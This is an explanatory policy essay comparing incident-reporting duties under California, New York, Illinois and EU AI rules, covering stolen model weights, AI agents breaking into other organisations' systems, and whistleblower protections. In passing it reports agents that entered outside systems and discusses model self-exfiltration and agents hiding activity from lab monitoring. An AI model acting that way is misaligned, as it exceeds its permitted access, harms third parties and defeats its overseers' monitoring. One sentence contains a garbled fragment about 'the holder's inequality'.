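The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul originally proposed a 15-day deadline, the same as California's, and only for incidents that had definitely occurred, but legislators negotiated the stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

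New York's deadline starts when a lab reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay. But New York also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a lab that is certain someone has copied its weights does not have to report the theft until it injures someone.

An earlier version of the bill had a looser test. It counted certain kinds of event as safety incidents if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the New York State Senate text. A theft of weights could meet that test on the day the lab discovered it. New York ended up with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of a safety incident.

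Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and requires developers to tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident has occurred. Illinois and New York can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

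Illinois has also gone further than the other two states by requiring audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see whatever is reasonably necessary, but can forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

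It is unclear whether such an audit would reveal a concealed theft. The audit covers compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. However, the framework must describe how the lab secures its weights and how it identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor has good reason to examine both. A clause on federal rules that could replace the state's also refers to audits of incident reporting, which suggests that legislators expected auditors to check that reporting.

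Much will depend on whether auditors test security directly or only compare written policies with the rules. The CIA's DevLAN network would have passed a check of its policies alone, so trying to copy a large file would be a better test.

### The European duty and its code

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities as appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

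The act's definition of a serious incident, as summarised in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), requires some kind of harm. This includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The definition is wider than those of the three states because it covers property damage, but it does not mention stolen weights.

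A voluntary code of practice goes further and mentions weights directly. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept these deadlines for a first report:

| If the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days |
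| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

Developers get half as long to report a break-in as they do to report a death, which makes sense because a quick warning about a break-in can still limit the damage.

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also keep its records of the incident for at least five years, which lets an investigator check later what it knew and when.

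"Exfiltration" means copying data out of a system, and a model that copies out its own weights has "self-exfiltrated". With "self" in brackets, the phrase appears to cover both a human thief and a model that escapes. But the deadline applies when the involvement of the developer's model "led to" the breach, directly or indirectly. If a thief uses a stolen password to copy the weights, the model was stolen but didn't cause the theft, so a lawyer could argue that no report is due. I expect that argument would fail, because it would leave the phrase covering little except self-exfiltration, but a lab reluctant to report could still use it.

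The meaning of "serious" is also open to dispute. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code* notes that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Commission has drafted guidance on incident reports, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that it covers high-risk AI systems, not the reporting duty for general-purpose models. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting form for those models, based on the code (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025)).

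Developers who don't sign the code can show that they comply with the act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then the agents had attacked Hugging Face and used the German wiki. The Medicare case spans that date, since the break-in happened in June and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. If the code covers a break-in at an Australian website, and the breach was serious enough, a report to the AI Office was due by 17 August at the latest.

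### Three invented events

Suppose a large American lab has signed the European code and has customers in Europe and in all three states. In March 2027 it discovers three incidents. An outsider has copied the weights of its newest model, though there is no sign yet that anyone has used them. A thief has taken logs containing customers' names and prompts. And an AI agent has broken into another company's system and read internal files, without injuring anyone or doing much damage.

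| Law | Weights copied, no known harm | Logs with customer data stolen | Agent enters another company's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report | Normally no report; Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if the deception rule applies |
| New York RAISE Act | No report | No report | Normally no report; office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours if the deception rule applies |
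| Illinois SB 315 | No report | No report | Normally no report; emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours if the deception rule applies |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office within 5 days, on the likelier reading | Normally no report | AI Office within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| EU data protection law | Normally no report | Data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the risk to people is unlikely | The other company may have to report if the files held personal data |

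In the two cases where the AI Office may receive a report, national authorities may have to receive one too.

A lab's duty to report is clearest when the logs are stolen, but only because of data protection law. American states also require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information about them, such as driver's licence numbers, are stolen. Those laws may not apply if the logs reveal a lab's experiments or its customers' business plans, because such secrets need not include personal details. A listed lab would also have to consider whether the theft was material to investors.

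The code's focus on models can also produce strange results. Hacktron's researchers used one of Anthropic's models to get into OpenAI's code repository. If they had been criminals and the breach serious, the code would have required Anthropic to report the break-in once it learned of its model's part in it. OpenAI would have had no such duty, because its own model was not involved.

Whether state laws require a lab to report the agent's break-in depends on whether the agent deceived the lab. An agent that slips out of a badly configured test and uses an exposed password may not deceive anyone. One that hides its activity from the lab's monitoring comes closer to meeting the reporting requirement, but the lab would still have to conclude that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab's own staff make that judgement first, and they can often reasonably conclude that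 it did not.

The biggest omission is that the incident-reporting rules in the three state laws and the European code don't require the lab to tell the company whose system its agent entered. The reports go to government bodies. A report to Sacramento or Brussels would not in itself have helped the Australian agency close the flaw in its website. The victim may have its own legal duty to warn its customers, but it can't warn them about an intrusion it doesn't know about.

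All three state laws also allow members of the public to report a critical safety incident. Researchers like those who uncovered the agents on the German wiki could report what they find, though the state offices may choose not to review their reports.

### Protection for employees who report

A government office is unlikely to learn of a concealed incident unless someone inside the lab reports it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for giving information, or bar them by contract from giving it, to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

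The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly than its incident-reporting rule does. The chapter's definition includes thefts of weights that result in damage to or loss of property, as well as those that result in injury. A security engineer who knows that her executives are hiding a theft of weights can therefore show a little more easily that she is a covered employee. But the wider definition affects only who is protected, not what the lab must report. If nobody has been hurt, the executives have probably not broken the incident-reporting rule by staying silent.

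The engineer could instead argue that the lab broke its own published framework for securing weights, or that the stolen model creates a catastrophic danger. The second argument is plausible because the definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from how a lab stores its models. But she would have to rely on a legal argument when she most needs a clear answer.

If the lab dismissed her, she would have to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, it can also order the lab to pay her legal fees. These rules should reduce the harm she risks by reporting, r in the holder's inequality, though suing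 a former employer is still miserable and can take two years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal, which came before SB 53, shows why the burden of proof matters. Under SB 53, if he had qualified for protection and shown that his warning to the board contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it had other sufficient reasons to dismiss him.

The protection has several gaps:

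- Researchers whose work has nothing to do with managing risk may not be covered employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report violations, but a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside it.
- The term "employee" appears to exclude contractors and outside evaluators, such as the six people from Apollo Research working at OpenAI.
- SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist, or who warns the organisation that an agent has broken into.
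- An employee who loses something and reports it herself gets no amnesty. The lab can't punish her for a protected report, but it may still be able to punish her for the loss.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. The lab must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. OpenAI's own framework for misalignment incidents lets any employee flag a case, not only covered employees.

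Illinois protects the same kind of employee and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients, but its whistleblower section omits California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The European code is broader in one respect, because it discourages retaliation against "any person" who gives authorities work-related information about systemic risks. But it lists this only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so anyone in Europe who needs protection in court must rely on general whistleblower law.

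A national rule could remove some of these differences. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The original bill would protect workers who report security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would help the security engineer much more than SB 53, because she could report the weakness without showing that a catastrophe might follow.

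### Should labs have to report more?

The main argument for a wider duty is that a government can do most about stolen weights before anyone has used them. It can look for the thief, warn other labs that use the same software, and prepare for attacks that the stolen model would make easier. Much of this is too late once people have been injured. California's legislators wrote that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a theft that has not yet led to injuries fits that description.

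Critics can reasonably reply that a wider duty would produce too many reports. "Unauthorised access" to weights could include a researcher opening a file the day before her manager approved her access. If a lab has 1,000 such cases a year and two real thefts, officials who receive reports of them all may overlook the thefts.

This is a good argument against requiring labs to report every irregular access, but a much weaker one against requiring them to report when weights have probably left their control. If labs reported whenever they thought this was at least 20% likely, and judged the odds correctly, officials would on average get no more than four false alarms for each real theft. That should be manageable, because only a few companies train such models.

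A second worry is that reports would leak from regulators. An office that received reports from every lab would hold a list of their weaknesses, which would be valuable to foreign spies. The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which California's legislators justified by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. These exemptions don't protect the reports from hackers, however. California also lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, which increases the risk of a leak, though officials must first strongly consider the risks to security.

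The best protection is to put little in the report. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A lab could state that someone had copied a named model's weights without explaining how. Officials who needed the technical details could read them at the lab, as Illinois allows its auditors to do. A short confidential report would also be of little use to other attackers, even if the lab had not yet fixed the flaw.

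A wider reporting duty might also discourage labs from looking for thefts, since a lab can't report what it hasn't found. The Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Audits that test whether a lab can detect a theft would be a more reliable safeguard, because a lab that had stopped looking would fail them.

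I think the arguments favour a wider duty to report stolen weights. The reports would be rare and could be short, and the European code already sets a five-day deadline for them. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well the code works, since the Commission would not even say when it received OpenAI's report about the German wiki.

The case is less clear for agents that enter other people's systems. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations in 2026, and many of those incidents may have been minor. If each one required a full report to four governments, staff might spend weeks on forms while a victim's system stayed open to attack. A better rule would require the lab to warn the victim first, within a day or two, and then send regulators a regular list of these warnings. Regulators could ask for full reports on serious cases and check with victims that the lab had warned them.
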